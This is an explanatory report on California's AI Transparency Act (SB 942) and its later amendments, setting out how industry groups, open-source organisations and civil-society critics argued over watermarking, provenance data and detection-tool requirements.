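# Industry and civil-society responses to California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942)

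## What the Act requires and how it has changed

The California AI Transparency Act covers generative AI, software that produces new text, images, video or sound on request. It requires the makers of these systems to put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio the systems create, and to give the public a free tool that reads the mark. State Senator Josh Becker, a Democrat who represents Silicon Valley, introduced it in January 2024 as Senate Bill 942 (SB 942), and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 19, 2024. The Legislature has since amended it twice. In 2025, Assembly Bill 853 (AB 853) delayed the Act and added duties for online platforms and camera makers. In September 2026, Becker's Senate Bill 1000 (SB 1000) rewrote much of it. Trade associations and civil-society groups took positions on both SB 942 and SB 1000, and several of the provisions they argued about have changed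 since 2024.

In a June 2024 press release, *Privacy Committee Approves Groundbreaking AI Transparency Bill*, Senator Josh Becker named political misinformation and deepfakes (fabricated recordings or pictures of real people) as the likely misuses of AI, and argued that consumers have a right to know when AI made something. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), an analysis of the bill, cited calls imitating President Biden's voice that told between 5,000 and 20,000 New Hampshire residents not to vote in a primary. It also cited a company that lost $25.6 million after a video call on which everyone except the victim was fake. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) added the "liar's dividend," in which a liar can dismiss a real recording as fake because people know that convincing fakes exist. The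 bill regulates the makers of AI tools rather than the people who use them to deceive, so it helps only where the deceiver used a system the law covers and the mark that system put on the content survived.

### One image, from creation to check

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), as Newsom signed it, treated the company behind an image generator as a "covered provider" if the system had more than 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users and was publicly accessible in California. Covered providers had to meet requirements for two kinds of label.

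The company had to offer users a manifest disclosure, which a person can easily perceive, such as a caption in the corner of a picture. Users could decline it. The company also had to include a latent disclosure, which is hidden and machine-readable, whether or not the user wanted one. As far as was "technically feasible and reasonable", the latent disclosure had to convey the provider's name, the system's name and version number, the time and date, and a unique identifier.

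Companies usually hide such a mark in metadata or in a watermark. Metadata is a structured description attached to a file, such as a record of the camera, time and location of a photograph. A watermark is part of the content itself, either a visible logo or a change to the picture too slight to notice. The Act doesn't prescribe either method, and the Assembly committee's staff pointed out that the drafters had carefully avoided the word "watermark". It does require the mark to be consistent with widely accepted industry standards. One candidate is the standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. If the picture is too small to hold all four facts, the company may embed a link to a permanent web page that lists them. Staff saw this as an advantage because a short link can repeat many times across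 an image, so a readable copy remains even if someone crops the picture of the flooded street.

If the user declines the caption and posts the picture, anyone who doubts it can upload the file, or paste its web address, into the provider's free detection tool. The tool shows whether that provider's system created or altered the image, along with any "system provenance data" it finds, which is information about the originating system or the content's authenticity that cannot reasonably be tied to a particular user. It must not show "personal provenance data", which could identify the user. The provider may not keep the uploaded file for longer than it needs to comply with the Act.

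Each provider's detection tool identifies only content made by that provider's own systems, so someone checking a piece of content has to guess which tool to use. The Act reduces this problem by requiring an application programming interface, which lets other software query the tool. In Senator Josh Becker's *Governor Signs Landmark AI Transparency Bill, Empowering Consumers to Identify AI-Generated Content*, the technology-policy author Tom Kemp predicted that these interfaces would create "an ecosystem of tools". A single service that queried many providers at once would remove most of the guesswork.

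The tool's narrow scope also makes it more technically plausible. General AI detectors look for statistical patterns and are often wrong. A provider, by contrast, knows exactly which mark to look for. The committee's staff suggested that an online service could also log everything it produces, perhaps as cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints computed from each file), and compare uploads with the log.

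The same staff described two remaining weaknesses. Screenshots, compression and ordinary editing software can strip a watermark fairly easily. Someone can also run a genuine photograph through a generator that adds only a watermark, which makes the real picture look fake. Checking for a watermark therefore can't settle whether the flood happened, though finding one comes close to showing that it didn't.

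### From the March 2024 draft to the signed law

SB 942 began in January 2024 as a bare statement of intent. Becker added the substance on March 20, in a draft that was much stricter about visible labels than the final law. The draft required providers to put both an unavoidable visible notice and a hidden mark on every image, video or multimedia item their systems made. Text needed only the visible notice, and audio on its own needed only the hidden mark. The detection tool also had to handle text. The file's metadata had to identify the content as AI-generated, name the tool that made it and give the date and time.

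The March draft also required providers to register with the state Department of Technology, which would publish a Generative AI Registry linking to each company's detection tool and could charge a fee to cover the cost of running the registry. The department would have to review the labelling rules every two years. Once a provider had "reason to believe" that a business using its system under licence had removed a disclosure, the provider had to cut off that business's access. The draft set no deadline for cutting off access and no start date for the Act.

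The registry was the first provision removed. The version of the bill printed on May 16, while it was still in the Senate, strikes out the registry, its fund and its fee, but keeps the compulsory visible label and still covers text. This was about a month before the Assembly rewrote the bill, so the registry's removal was not part of the August bargaining after which the trade groups dropped their opposition.

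The Assembly privacy committee heard the bill on June 18 and rewrote it through amendments made on June 20. Providers would now offer a visible label, which users could refuse. The amendments removed text from the list of covered content because the committee believed nobody could yet embed disclosures in text at scale. But the new list still ended in "other digital content", which staff warned could be read to include text. The hidden mark now had to carry the four facts that remain in the signed law, as well as which parts of the content the system had created or altered. The amendments also dropped the two-yearly review. Becker's June 21 press release still said the bill would label content with both visible and imperceptible disclosures, although only users who asked for the visible one would get it.

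The licence rule also reached roughly its signed form in June. Providers had to require licensees to keep the system's marking capability, and had to revoke a licence within 72 hours of discovering that the licensee had disabled it. Revocation now depended on actual knowledge rather than "reason to believe". The committee presented the rule as a way of handling open-source software, which anyone can download and alter. The law cannot make the marking code impossible to remove, but it can take away the right to use a system without it, an approach staff called "a relatively light touch".

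The remaining changes were smaller, and most came late. The version printed on July 3, after the two Assembly policy stages, allowed city attorneys and county counsel, as well as the Attorney General, to enforce the bill. On August 19 the Legislature replaced "other digital content" with a closed list of image, video and audio, which excluded text. The same amendments dropped the fifth fact, "which parts", from both the hidden mark and the tool, made the required contents subject to technical feasibility, and set a start date of January 1, 2026.

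Four more changes appear when one sets the August 19 text beside the enrolled bill, for which the California Legislature lists a single further amendment, on August 23:

- The deadline for revoking a licence grew from 72 to 96 hours.
- "Technically feasible" became "technically feasible and reasonable".
- Providers gained the right to limit access to the detection tool where it endangered their systems.
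- Products offering exclusively non-user-generated video games, television, streaming, films or "interactive experiences" fell outside the Act.

A day later, the trade groups changed their position to neutral in TechNet's *SB 942 AI Transparency Act Removing Opposition* (2024). The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 and the Senate on August 29.

The Act's definition of a generative AI system still includes systems that produce text, as it did in the broader draft, but TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* noted that the duties apply only to images, video and audio.

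### AB 853 and the staggered dates

The Assembly committee described SB 942 as the first of three steps: label what AI makes, label what cameras and recorders capture, and make the large platforms show people the labels. AB 853, by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, added the other two, and Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025. The bill, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), delayed the start of SB 942's duties from January 1 to August 2, 2026, and set later dates for the new duties.

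From January 1, 2027, large online platforms must check the content they distribute for provenance data, which records where a file came from and how it has changed. These platforms are social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging services and stand-alone search engines with more than 2,000,000 unique monthly users. They must let users inspect the data and tell them when it reliably shows that AI made or substantially altered an item, or that a recording device captured it. They may not knowingly remove the data if keeping it is technically feasible. In the flooded-street example, the stranger would no longer need to guess which generator to check, because the platform would read the mark for her. However, platforms must check only for data that follows the widely adopted specifications of an established standards body.

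Starting on the same date, websites that offer AI systems for download may not knowingly make available one that does not place the required disclosures. Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must meet a similar requirement for devices first produced for sale in California on or after January 1, 2028. These devices must embed a hidden mark by default and let users choose whether to include it, as far as this is feasible and complies with the same kind of standard.

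The first duties took effect on August 2, 2026. The title of Senator Josh Becker's release, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, is a day early. In the release, the chairs of a European working group said the European Union's marking rules were aligned with California's and would also apply from August 2.

### What SB 1000 changed

Becker wrote SB 1000 as an urgency bill, which takes effect on enactment. It was meant to amend the Act before the duties enacted in 2024 began to apply on August 2, but the Assembly didn't pass it until August 25 and it became law on September 30. The duties therefore applied in their original form for about eight weeks.

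His reasons are in the committee analyses that CalMatters (2026) publishes alongside the final text. He argued that visible labels suggest to viewers that anything unlabelled is authentic, which nobody can promise. He thought the law described the leading marking technologies inaccurately. He also saw a mismatch with AB 853, under which platforms would look only for marks that follow recognised standards, while SB 942 did not oblige developers to use them. This mismatch is smaller than he suggested, because SB 942 already required consistency with "widely accepted industry standards". SB 1000 tightens the wording by requiring the hidden mark to be compliant or interoperable with such standards and by tying the definition of provenance data to a standards body's specifications.

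On the user threshold, Becker argued that marking costs little compared with developing a model. Senate staff said the purpose was to reach people who download and modify open-source systems.

Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a law firm's client alert, goes through the changes one by one. The main ones are these:

| Subject | Before SB 1000 | Since September 30, 2026 |
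|---|---|---|
| User threshold | More than 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users | None; any generative AI system publicly accessible in California |
| Visible-label option | Provider must offer it | No requirement |
| Checking tool | Provider's own free "AI detection tool"; no personal provenance data in its output | Free "disclosure verification tool", which may be a third party's; shows personal information only with that person's express consent |
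| Minor edits | No exception | Excludes changes to brightness, contrast or colour, sharpening, saturating, resizing, scaling, cropping, format conversion and audio noise removal |
| Licensees | Contract must preserve marking; provider revokes the licence within 96 hours of discovering a breach | Provider has 72 hours to end the licensee's authorisation or send notice; after notice, licensee has 96 hours to comply or stop, and to report back; provider reports failures to the Attorney General |
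| Entertainment exemption | Exclusively non-user-generated games, television, streaming, films and interactive experiences | Exclusively non-user-generated video games |
| Assistive technology | No special rule | Exempt until January 1, 2029; after that the hidden mark must identify such systems |

SB 942 required a hidden mark in content a system "created". SB 1000 extends the requirement to content the system altered, except for minor edits, and the mark must record whether the system created or altered the content. SB 1000 also removes the words "and reasonable", which the trade groups had seen added in August 2024, so technical feasibility is the only remaining limit on the requirement. Providers have no duty to monitor what their licensees do.

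Amendments of August 21 changed three of the points in the table, so commentary from June and July 2026 describes earlier wording on them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) analysed the version of June 9. That version already gave providers 72 hours to act against a licensee, but it had no notice-and-repair procedure. It also kept the 2024 entertainment exemption unchanged, whereas the final text removes television, streaming, films and interactive experiences from that exemption.

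The rules for assistive technology changed most often. As introduced, SB 1000 exempted accessibility products built to keep their output from being downloaded or stored. A disability-rights group, concerned about people who speak through AI voices, later asked for an exemption for audio-based tools. Becker feared that bad actors could use an outright exemption to avoid disclosure, so the June version instead required the hidden mark to state whether a system was primarily assistive. The final text exempts these systems until 2029, then applies the June labelling rule.

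## Technology trade groups and AI developers

Four trade associations, led by TechNet, jointly wrote in opposition to SB 942 when it came before the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2024. TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and NetChoice represent technology companies, and the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) lobbies for business in general.

### The case against the March draft

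The coalition objected to the bill in an April 9 letter from TechNet (2024) to the committee's chair. It shared the aim of building trust in online content but thought the bill held companies to "technically infeasible and impossible standards".

The coalition wanted California to wait for the federal government. President Biden's executive order on AI had told the Department of Commerce to identify standards and methods for tracking, labelling and detecting synthetic content, and the coalition argued that rules based on that work would be better grounded and the same in every state. In the meantime, it preferred "disclosure", some way of alerting consumers to AI-generated content, and wanted to postpone watermarking until the technology was cheaper and more consistent. It didn't explain whether disclosure meant a label on each picture or just a notice inside the product. Waiting would have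 worked out poorly, because President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

The coalition also wanted text removed from the bill, arguing that no program could watermark it. This objection applied more to the detection tool than to the visible label that the March draft required on text. The label needs no watermark, but without one, a provider's detection tool would have had to rely on logs or guess from writing style.

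The coalition also argued that a company can mark what its own system makes but can't reliably detect what a competitor's system made. It asked for a clearer distinction between the two in the bill's "standards for large online platforms". SB 942 had no such standards, and even the March draft required each provider's tool to cover only that provider's own output. A rival bill by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, AB 3211, did put duties on large platforms, and the subject line of the coalition's April letter reads "SB 942 (Wicks)", although Becker wrote SB 942. The coalition had probably copied the passage from its objections to Wicks's bill.

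Finally, it called the state registry redundant because providers already had to put their detection tools on their own websites. It also saw no need for a fee or open-ended regulatory powers. The redundancy argument is weak, since a public list would have helped people who otherwise have to guess which tool to try.

Becker answered the technical objections in the California Legislature's analysis for the April 16 hearing. He granted that studies had exposed weaknesses in watermarks and third-party detectors, but didn't think they justified abandoning transparency. Marking would not stop every abuse, he wrote, but would give "a measure of protection against harm", and the bill reflected the need to change safeguards as attackers changed their methods. The draft included a review every two years, the obvious way to update the safeguards, but the June amendments removed it. The Legislature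 has since made updates itself by amending the Act twice.

### How well the marks hold up

The coalition cited research at the University of Maryland to support its claim that watermarks were unreliable. It said the researchers had broken every watermarking method then available and had also inserted fake marks into images. It did not give a title or date for the work.

A forged mark misleads anyone who checks it, while removing a mark leaves viewers no worse informed than they were before the law, as long as they don't treat its absence as proof that a picture is real. Becker's April 2024 reply discussed abuse in general but did not address forgery.

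By 2026 Becker was making part of the coalition's case himself. In his statement on SB 1000, which CalMatters reproduces, he wrote that some marking methods were not yet robust enough to survive deliberate attacks, including spoofing (the forgery problem), or certain routine changes to a file. The Legislature's findings in SB 1000 describe provenance technology as "still developing". Assembly staff also called watermarking "in its infancy" in their June 2026 analysis, but that is poor evidence of the technology's state at the time, because they had copied the passage almost word for word from their 2024 analysis.

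WITNESS, a civil-society organisation that supports the law and helps people capture and preserve video evidence, reviewed the provenance records in circulation on major platforms. It described the results in its *Statement of Support for SB 1000 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2026). Content Credentials, the dominant format in practice, are built on the C2PA standard and tie a signed record to the exact contents of a file. Even a minor edit breaks the tie, and the editing software has to write a new record that points back to the old one. WITNESS found that broken ties with no replacement record were among the most common causes of lost provenance, but gave no figures. The finding suggests that a mark can fail without anyone trying to defeat it, though it concerns ordinary handling of attached records and so doesn't test the Maryland result, which was about deliberate attacks on watermarks.

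The evidence on adoption consists mostly of promises. According to the April 2024 Senate analysis, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had voluntarily committed to the White House in July 2023 to develop provenance or watermarking systems for audio and visual content generated by their new public systems. They had also committed to develop tools or interfaces for checking whether an item came from their own system. OpenAI had also announced that it would add C2PA metadata to images made with ChatGPT and its DALL-E 3 developer interface.

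These commitments make the word "impossible" hard to defend for images, video and audio, because the core of SB 942 is also a hidden mark plus a checking tool limited to the provider's own output. The White House version was narrower. It left out content that people can readily tell from reality, such as the default voice of an AI assistant, and the Act has no such exception. The commitments also don't show how many generators marked their output, or how many marks survived once a file began to circulate, and neither the coalition nor Becker gave figures for either.

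### From opposition to neutrality

The coalition's objections changed little between April and June 2024, even though the bill changed. TechNet's *Floor Alert*, a short appeal to legislators before a vote, asked them to reject the May 16 version. It is undated, but the coalition probably wrote it for the Senate vote, since the California Legislature lists the bill as passing the Senate on May 21. The coalition had deleted its section on the registry because Becker had removed the registry from the bill, but it still objected to a registry in the opening sentence.

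TechNet (2024) repeated the mistake in a June 11 letter to the chairs of the two Assembly committees that were about to hear the bill. The letter also kept the passage about large online platforms, which still did not correspond to anything in SB 942. The complaint about text did apply, because the May version of the bill covered text, but the coalition had softened it. It now described text watermarking as "in its infancy", whereas in April it had said the technology did not exist. It called compliance "nearly impossible" and dropped its explicit request that the bill exclude text. In April, May and June, the coalition said it hoped to suggest amendments "soon".

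A week later, the Assembly privacy committee removed text from the covered content and made the visible label optional for users. The coalition still objected that the marks were unreliable and that a federal standard would be preferable. Committee staff quoted only the second objection in the Legislature's summary of arguments against the bill.

TechNet withdrew the coalition's opposition on August 24. It told Becker that the bill would still require "significant investment and in some cases innovation", but that the amendments and the later start date had eased its concerns about feasibility and the integrity of AI systems. TechNet didn't specify which amendments, but CalChamber (2024) listed them in its end-of-session report on legislation: the limits on access to the detection tool, the word "reasonable", the 96-hour deadline for revoking a licence and the later start date.

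Of these points, only the delay appears in the April or June letters. The coalition's public arguments were about whether the state should legislate at all and what the bill should cover, but it settled for more leeway in complying.

| Request or concession | Act as signed in 2024 | Act since SB 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for federal standards | Refused | Refused, though marks must comply or work with recognised industry standards |
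| Disclosure first, watermarking later | Refused; hidden mark compulsory | Hidden mark still compulsory; no duty to offer a visible label |
| Remove text | Granted | Unchanged |
| Separate a provider's own content from other companies' | Already so; the tool covered only the provider's own output | Unchanged for providers; under AB 853, large platforms must read other companies' marks from 2027 |
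| Drop the registry and fee | Granted by May 16, 2024 | Unchanged |
| Limits on access to the checking tool | Granted | Kept, and extended to malicious misuse of the tool |
| Duty limited to what is "reasonable" as well as feasible | Granted | Withdrawn |
| 96 hours to revoke a licence | Granted | 72 hours to end the licensee's authorisation or send a notice |
| Later start | January 1, 2026 | August 2, 2026, under AB 853 |

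The coalition can't take sole credit for the end of the registry. Oakland Privacy, a civil-liberties group, had objected to it as well.

### The video game exemption

The Act exempts entertainment products, an exemption that the coalition's letters never mentioned. In the June 2026 analysis, California Legislature staff traced it to the video game industry's concerns about SB 942, but did not identify a company or explain the concerns.

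An early version of SB 1000 would have narrowed the exemption to games that cannot produce highly realistic content. Becker restored the 2024 wording in June after negotiations with the industry and the committee. The August amendments then removed the exemption for film, television and streaming services but kept it for games, without the realism test.

### OpenAI, Microsoft, Adobe and the rival bill

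The California Legislature's June 2024 analysis of SB 942 lists no AI developer by name among the bill's registered supporters and opponents. The trade groups spoke for their members collectively, but a trade group's position can differ from what an individual member wants, as happened with AB 3211 that same summer.

Wicks's bill overlapped almost entirely with SB 942 but went further by requiring watermarks specifically and by covering social media platforms and makers of recording devices as well as makers of generators. ITPro's *OpenAI pledges support for AI watermarking rules* reports that BSA, a software trade group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe, told Californian regulators earlier in 2024 that the bill was "unworkable", partly because of its short deadlines for giving notice of watermark failures. After amendments removed the notice requirement, OpenAI backed the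 bill, and Microsoft and Adobe reportedly did the same.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wicks in support of her bill. He said that new technology and standards can help people understand where online content comes from, and stressed that this is important in an election year (Waters, 2024, *California AI Watermarking Bill Garners OpenAI Support*). Neither report mentions SB 942, Becker's bill. Kwon's letter is not evidence of OpenAI's view of SB 942, because a company could have supported both bills or only Wicks's, which spread the work to camera makers and platforms.

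Wicks's AB 3211 passed the Assembly 62–0 and cleared the Senate Appropriations Committee. Bloomberg Law's *Comprehensive AI Watermarking Legislation Passed in California* (2024) reported that the Legislature had sent SB 942 to the governor and adjourned without considering AB 3211. CCIA's review of the session, *California Capitol Closeout* (2024), called AB 3211 the more controversial of the two bills and said its breadth and complexity would make it hard to implement at scale.

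### The coalition against AB 853

Wicks brought back the duties for platforms and recording devices in 2025 with AB 853, and TechNet's coalition opposed them. TechNet's *Floor Alert* of September 2025 welcomed the later start dates but still asked for a no vote. It argued that a second set of mandates was premature because SB 942 had not yet taken effect and bodies such as C2PA were still writing their standards. It said that putting provenance data into every new camera and recorder would raise costs with little benefit, especially for devices sold to businesses, which use them differently from consumers. The coalition also objected that amendments on September 5 had added duties for large platforms and for sites that host AI systems, leaving little time to discuss them.

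The earlier complaint about other companies' content now applied to an actual requirement. The coalition wrote that AB 853 left unclear whether platforms were responsible for third-party or embedded material, and who would be liable after someone altered content downstream. Part of the difficulty is smaller than in the 2024 letters, which were about detecting the output of a competitor's generator. AB 853 requires platforms to look only for provenance data in widely adopted formats, which is much easier than recognising unmarked content.

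The Assembly gave AB 853 final approval on September 12 by 60 votes to 4, according to the California Legislature's record. The coalition had opposed the law, which also gave coalition members seven more months before SB 942's requirements began.

### SB 1000 and the dispute over licences

By June 2026 TechNet had moved to "support if amended", meaning it would back the bill if its author made stated changes. In comments printed in the California Legislature's analysis of SB 1000, TechNet praised Becker for putting hidden marks ahead of "unfeasible manifest labeling requirements". In April 2024 the coalition had wanted disclosure first and watermarking later. TechNet seems to have adopted nearly the opposite view, although the older letter uses "disclosure" too vaguely for an exact comparison.

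TechNet asked for three changes, including an exemption for business-to-business uses. It argued that a provider does not know or control what its customers generate. The final text, as published by CalMatters, contains no such exemption. TechNet's argument was not strong, because the Act penalises a provider for failing to mark content, whatever the content shows, and a system can mark a picture without the provider knowing what is in it.

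It also wanted providers to be free to use limited operational data to maintain and improve their checking tools, because it thought the bill relied too heavily on user feedback. Becker kept the bill's restriction, under which a provider may not collect or keep personal information from the tool's users, or from the files they submit, beyond what is "strictly necessary" to comply, except to contact users who have agreed to be contacted. The restriction covers only personal information, so a provider can still collect other data, such as the number of failed checks.

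TechNet got most of what it wanted on its remaining request. It had objected that the bill made model developers police their customers, and it asked for direct duties on licensees. In August the Legislature added a notice-and-repair procedure that puts such a duty on licensees. SB 1000 also makes any "violator" liable for $5,000 per violation, whereas the 2024 Act exposed licensees to injunctions and legal costs. Developers still have to act on violations they know about.

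Other organisations besides TechNet also pressed for changes to the licence rule. In late June 2026 GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, announced that it had joined Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face and Mozilla in a letter on the Act and SB 1000. Black Forest Labs, an AI developer that makes image generators, thus took a public position on the Act in its own name. GitHub and Hugging Face had a further interest because both host AI systems for download, and AB 853's duties for such sites begin in January 2027.

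GitHub objected to requiring developers to revoke licences. Open-source licences are meant to be perpetual and irrevocable, so that programmers can build on each other's code without fear of losing the right to use it. A law that forces a developer to withdraw a licence would conflict with those terms and create uncertainty for every project that depends on the licensed code. GitHub also argued that revocation was unnecessary because the law already covers anyone who modifies and deploys a system. That is true only because SB 1000 removed the user threshold, which had exempted small operators from the Act. As an alternative, GitHub pointed to the European Union's code of practice, under which developers need only notify downstream users of good practice in documentation.

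Free-software advocates disagreed. In *Another Reason to Give Up GitHub!*, published by the Software Freedom Conservancy, Kühn (2026) argued that GitHub had misdescribed how free and open-source licences work, and that the AI systems in question were not free software anyway. WITNESS agreed with the Conservancy and noted that the GPL, a widely used free-software licence, also terminates when a user violates it. The comparison is only partly fair, because the GPL terminates for a breach of its own terms, while GitHub was objecting to a condition that the state would add.

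The August amendments gave the open-source group part of what it wanted. Developers must now tell licensees about their obligations when granting a licence, which is similar to the European approach, and can respond to a violation by sending a notice without revoking the licence. But a licensee that doesn't repair its system in time must give up every copy and modified version of it, so the right to use the software still depends on keeping the marks. Senate staff found no registered opposition to SB 1000 on August 25, the day the Assembly passed it, but their list of supporters did not include TechNet.

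## Civil-society groups and independent critics

Few groups outside the industry took a formal position on SB 942. Becker had no outside sponsor for the bill, and when the Senate Judiciary Committee heard it in April 2024 no group had registered unconditional support. The committee analyses from the California Legislature, and the release that Senator Josh Becker issued at the signing, record these positions:

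| Date and occasion | Support | Support if amended |
|---|---|---|
| April 16, 2024: Senate Judiciary Committee, SB 942 | None | Oakland Privacy |
| June 18, 2024: Assembly privacy committee, SB 942 | PERK Advocacy, Transparency Coalition | Oakland Privacy |
| September 19, 2024: signing of SB 942 | PERK Advocacy, Transparency Coalition, Oakland Privacy, CITED | None |
| April 13, 2026: Senate privacy committee, SB 1000 | Transparency Coalition, ForensicVB | CITED |
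| June 16, 2026: Assembly privacy committee, SB 1000 | Transparency Coalition, ForensicVB, Center for AI and Digital Policy | CITED, Disability Rights California, TechNet |

PERK Advocacy (Protection of the Educational Rights of Kids) registered its support in June 2024, but committee staff printed no reasons for its position. Drew Liebert, director of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), a project of Common Cause California, said at the signing that the law would give internet users "a fighting chance" to tell whether a video or post was fake.

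Becker's release also listed Oakland Privacy among the bill's strong supporters. He didn't say why the group had changed its position. By then he had dropped the state registry the group disliked, but the bill still included the detection tool, which it disliked even more.

The Transparency Coalition worked closely with Senator Josh Becker. Its co-founder Jai Jaisimha said in an August 2026 release from the senator that the coalition had supported Becker in "crafting and passing" the original Act. Its 2026 argument for SB 1000 opens with the same sentence as Becker's statement on the bill. The coalition's support therefore adds little independent evidence that the law works.

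None of these lists includes the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) or Consumer Reports. Rachel Bhagwat, a lobbyist for ACLU California Action, attended the Assembly Judiciary Committee's hearing on July 2, 2024, when it considered SB 942. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), she opposed two mental-health bills, SB 42 and SB 402, but did not speak on SB 942. Her silence is not evidence that the ACLU supported or opposed SB 942.

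### Tom Kemp's testimony

Tom Kemp, who helped draft the bill, made most of the public case for it. According to his blog's index, he published an introduction to the California AI Transparency Act on January 17, 2024, two months before Becker first added detailed content to SB 942.

At an early hearing, Kemp held up a pack of gum and argued that if the law can require a food label on gum, it should require one on a technology that Google's chief executive considers more profound than fire. Alan Kyle, who works in technology policy, recounted this in Techdirt's *Regulations For Generative AI Should Be Based On Reality, Not Hallucinations*. He called the analogy fun but not useful, because regulating food raises different legal questions from regulating expression. A mark on a file is also easier to lose than a label on a gum wrapper, since it may not survive a screenshot.

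Kemp, the only speaker in support on July 2, gave a fuller case in seven points, three of which were precedents. He said that SB 942 followed a bipartisan federal proposal, the AI Labeling Act, and that the largest developers had already pledged to do what the bill required. He also argued that the European Union's AI Act would oblige them to provide comparable transparency anyway, so they could do the same for Californians. He attributed the developers' pledges to President Biden's executive order on AI, but they were the voluntary commitments of July 2023, which preceded the order.

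The European precedent was the most persuasive, since a company that has built a marking system for one market can use it in another. But it supports the hidden mark better than the free public checking tool. The passage of the EU law that the California Legislature quoted in April 2024 calls for machine-readable marks that make detection possible, but doesn't mention such a tool.

To show that the bill was feasible, Kemp pointed to Google's SynthID watermarking system and to new labelling features from Meta and Snapchat. He also stressed that the bill prescribed no particular technology, quoting an affiliate professor at the University of Washington who had said it lacked a "heavy handed set of requirements". The name is garbled in the transcript, but the professor was almost certainly Jaisimha, whose coalition was one of the bill's two registered supporters.

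Kemp also assured the committee that the bill would not stifle innovation because it covered only the largest providers. Two years later, SB 1000 removed the user threshold, which gave anyone who had accepted the 2024 bill because it spared small developers reason to view the new one differently. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, told the California Legislature in 2026 that removing the threshold was part of "an appropriate expansion" of Californians' rights.

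### Oakland Privacy and the detection tool

Oakland Privacy wanted AI companies to label their output but opposed the tool for reading the labels. It thought a "buyer beware" approach would leave people unable to tell what was authentic in public debate. It expected the problem to be worst in the highest-stakes debates, which give people the most reason to generate persuasive fakes. It argued that disclosure would bring "a modicum of accuracy" without banning or removing anything.

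Oakland Privacy objected to the state endorsing detectors through both the compulsory tool and the public registry. It accepted that detectors would improve, but told the Senate committee that the existing ones were so flawed that state approval of them was "misguided and inappropriate". Its main example was Content at Scale, a large commercial detector that had rated sections of the United States Constitution as highly likely to be AI-generated. Such detectors look for predictable wording, repetition and uniform sentence length, which are also features of poor human writing. Oakland Privacy expected the tools to flag people writing in a second language as well.

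The Assembly privacy committee replied in June that a provider had to recognise only its own system's output. Whether this answers the objection depends on how the tool works. In April, Senate staff had listed four detection methods from a Brookings Institution guide. Three of these (watermarks, metadata records and databases of past output) rely on something the provider has set up in advance. The fourth, post-hoc detection, works without such preparation and must estimate from statistical patterns whether AI made the content.

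Because Content at Scale's detector worked post hoc, it had to infer authorship from style, and it misclassified eighteenth-century legal prose that matched its criteria for machine writing. A provider under SB 942 can avoid this guesswork by choosing a watermark that would almost never occur by chance in an ordinary photograph.

The log of hashes that Assembly staff suggested would miss altered files, a weakness they didn't mention. Identical files produce identical hashes, but changing a single pixel produces an entirely different one, so the log would match a picture straight from the generator but not the same picture after a social network had compressed it. Providers can use looser fingerprints that similar images share, but these produce some false matches.

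The committee's reply holds for images, video and audio. It would not have worked for the draft Oakland Privacy had read, because that draft also required the tool to handle text but did not require a hidden mark in it. Staff noted that the group's examples were mainly about text, which the committee was removing from the bill at the same hearing.

TechNet's lobbyist, Lizzie Cootsona, raised another concern on July 2, telling the Judiciary Committee that bad actors might use detection tools to find loopholes in the technology. Someone could alter a fake slightly, upload it, and repeat until the tool no longer recognised it. The August amendments let providers limit access to the tool, which would slow such attempts.

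Oakland Privacy got the registry removed, but the tool remained. SB 1000 later renamed it a "disclosure verification tool", which at least no longer suggests that it can detect AI in general. The Center for AI and Digital Policy praised the change as a move from passive detection to embedded disclosure, but this overstates it because the 2024 Act already required an embedded mark and a tool that could read it.

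### Alan Kyle's two articles

Kyle wrote his first Techdirt article while the bill still required visible labels on images, video and text. He argued that users could delete a notice placed before generated text, so the law would give readers a false sense of protection. He also thought labeling everything was excessive, since a picture of him playing basketball on the moon would fool nobody, and a designer using an AI feature in Photoshop would not want a watermark across an advertisement. He doubted that such a requirement would survive a First Amendment challenge.

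Kyle's remaining objection was to the detection tool. OpenAI had withdrawn its own detector in 2023 for low accuracy, and he asked why a less careful company would do better just because the law required it. OpenAI's detector was a post-hoc tool for text, so this example has the same limits as Oakland Privacy's.

The June amendments removed AI-generated text from the bill's coverage and made the visible label optional. Kyle wrote on LinkedIn that the changes "fix the biggest issues I had with the bill". Kemp then used a nearly identical sentence as one of his seven points, attributing it to an unnamed critic. In Techdirt's *California AI Bill Tells GenAI Startups To Nerd Harder*, Kyle complained that the quotation misrepresented his overall view, and he edited his post to say that the changes fixed only "some of" the issues. Kemp had represented the original post fairly, but Kyle still thought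 the compulsory detection tool made the bill "fundamentally flawed".

He tested the amended bill against the abuses its supporters cited, beginning with the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire. A voter is unlikely to record such a call and upload it to a detection tool. The person behind the calls would decline the optional label, and an audio file's metadata is irrelevant when the sound is played over a phone line. Other laws had meanwhile dealt with the case. The man responsible faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and the Federal Communications Commission had made AI robocalls illegal.

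Kyle was right that the bill would not have protected the voters who heard the message. His point about metadata is weaker, because the bill also allowed a provider to hide a watermark in the sound itself. A watermark might survive a phone call, although phone lines discard much of the signal. Some calls would have gone to voicemail, and a journalist or investigator could have run those recordings through several providers' tools. If a covered system had made the voice and the watermark had survived, one of those tools could have identified the system, which would have helped an investigation.

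The other two examples are harder for the bill to address. An employee on a fake video call cannot check it during the meeting. When students make fake nude pictures of a classmate, proving the pictures are fake does not undo the harm.

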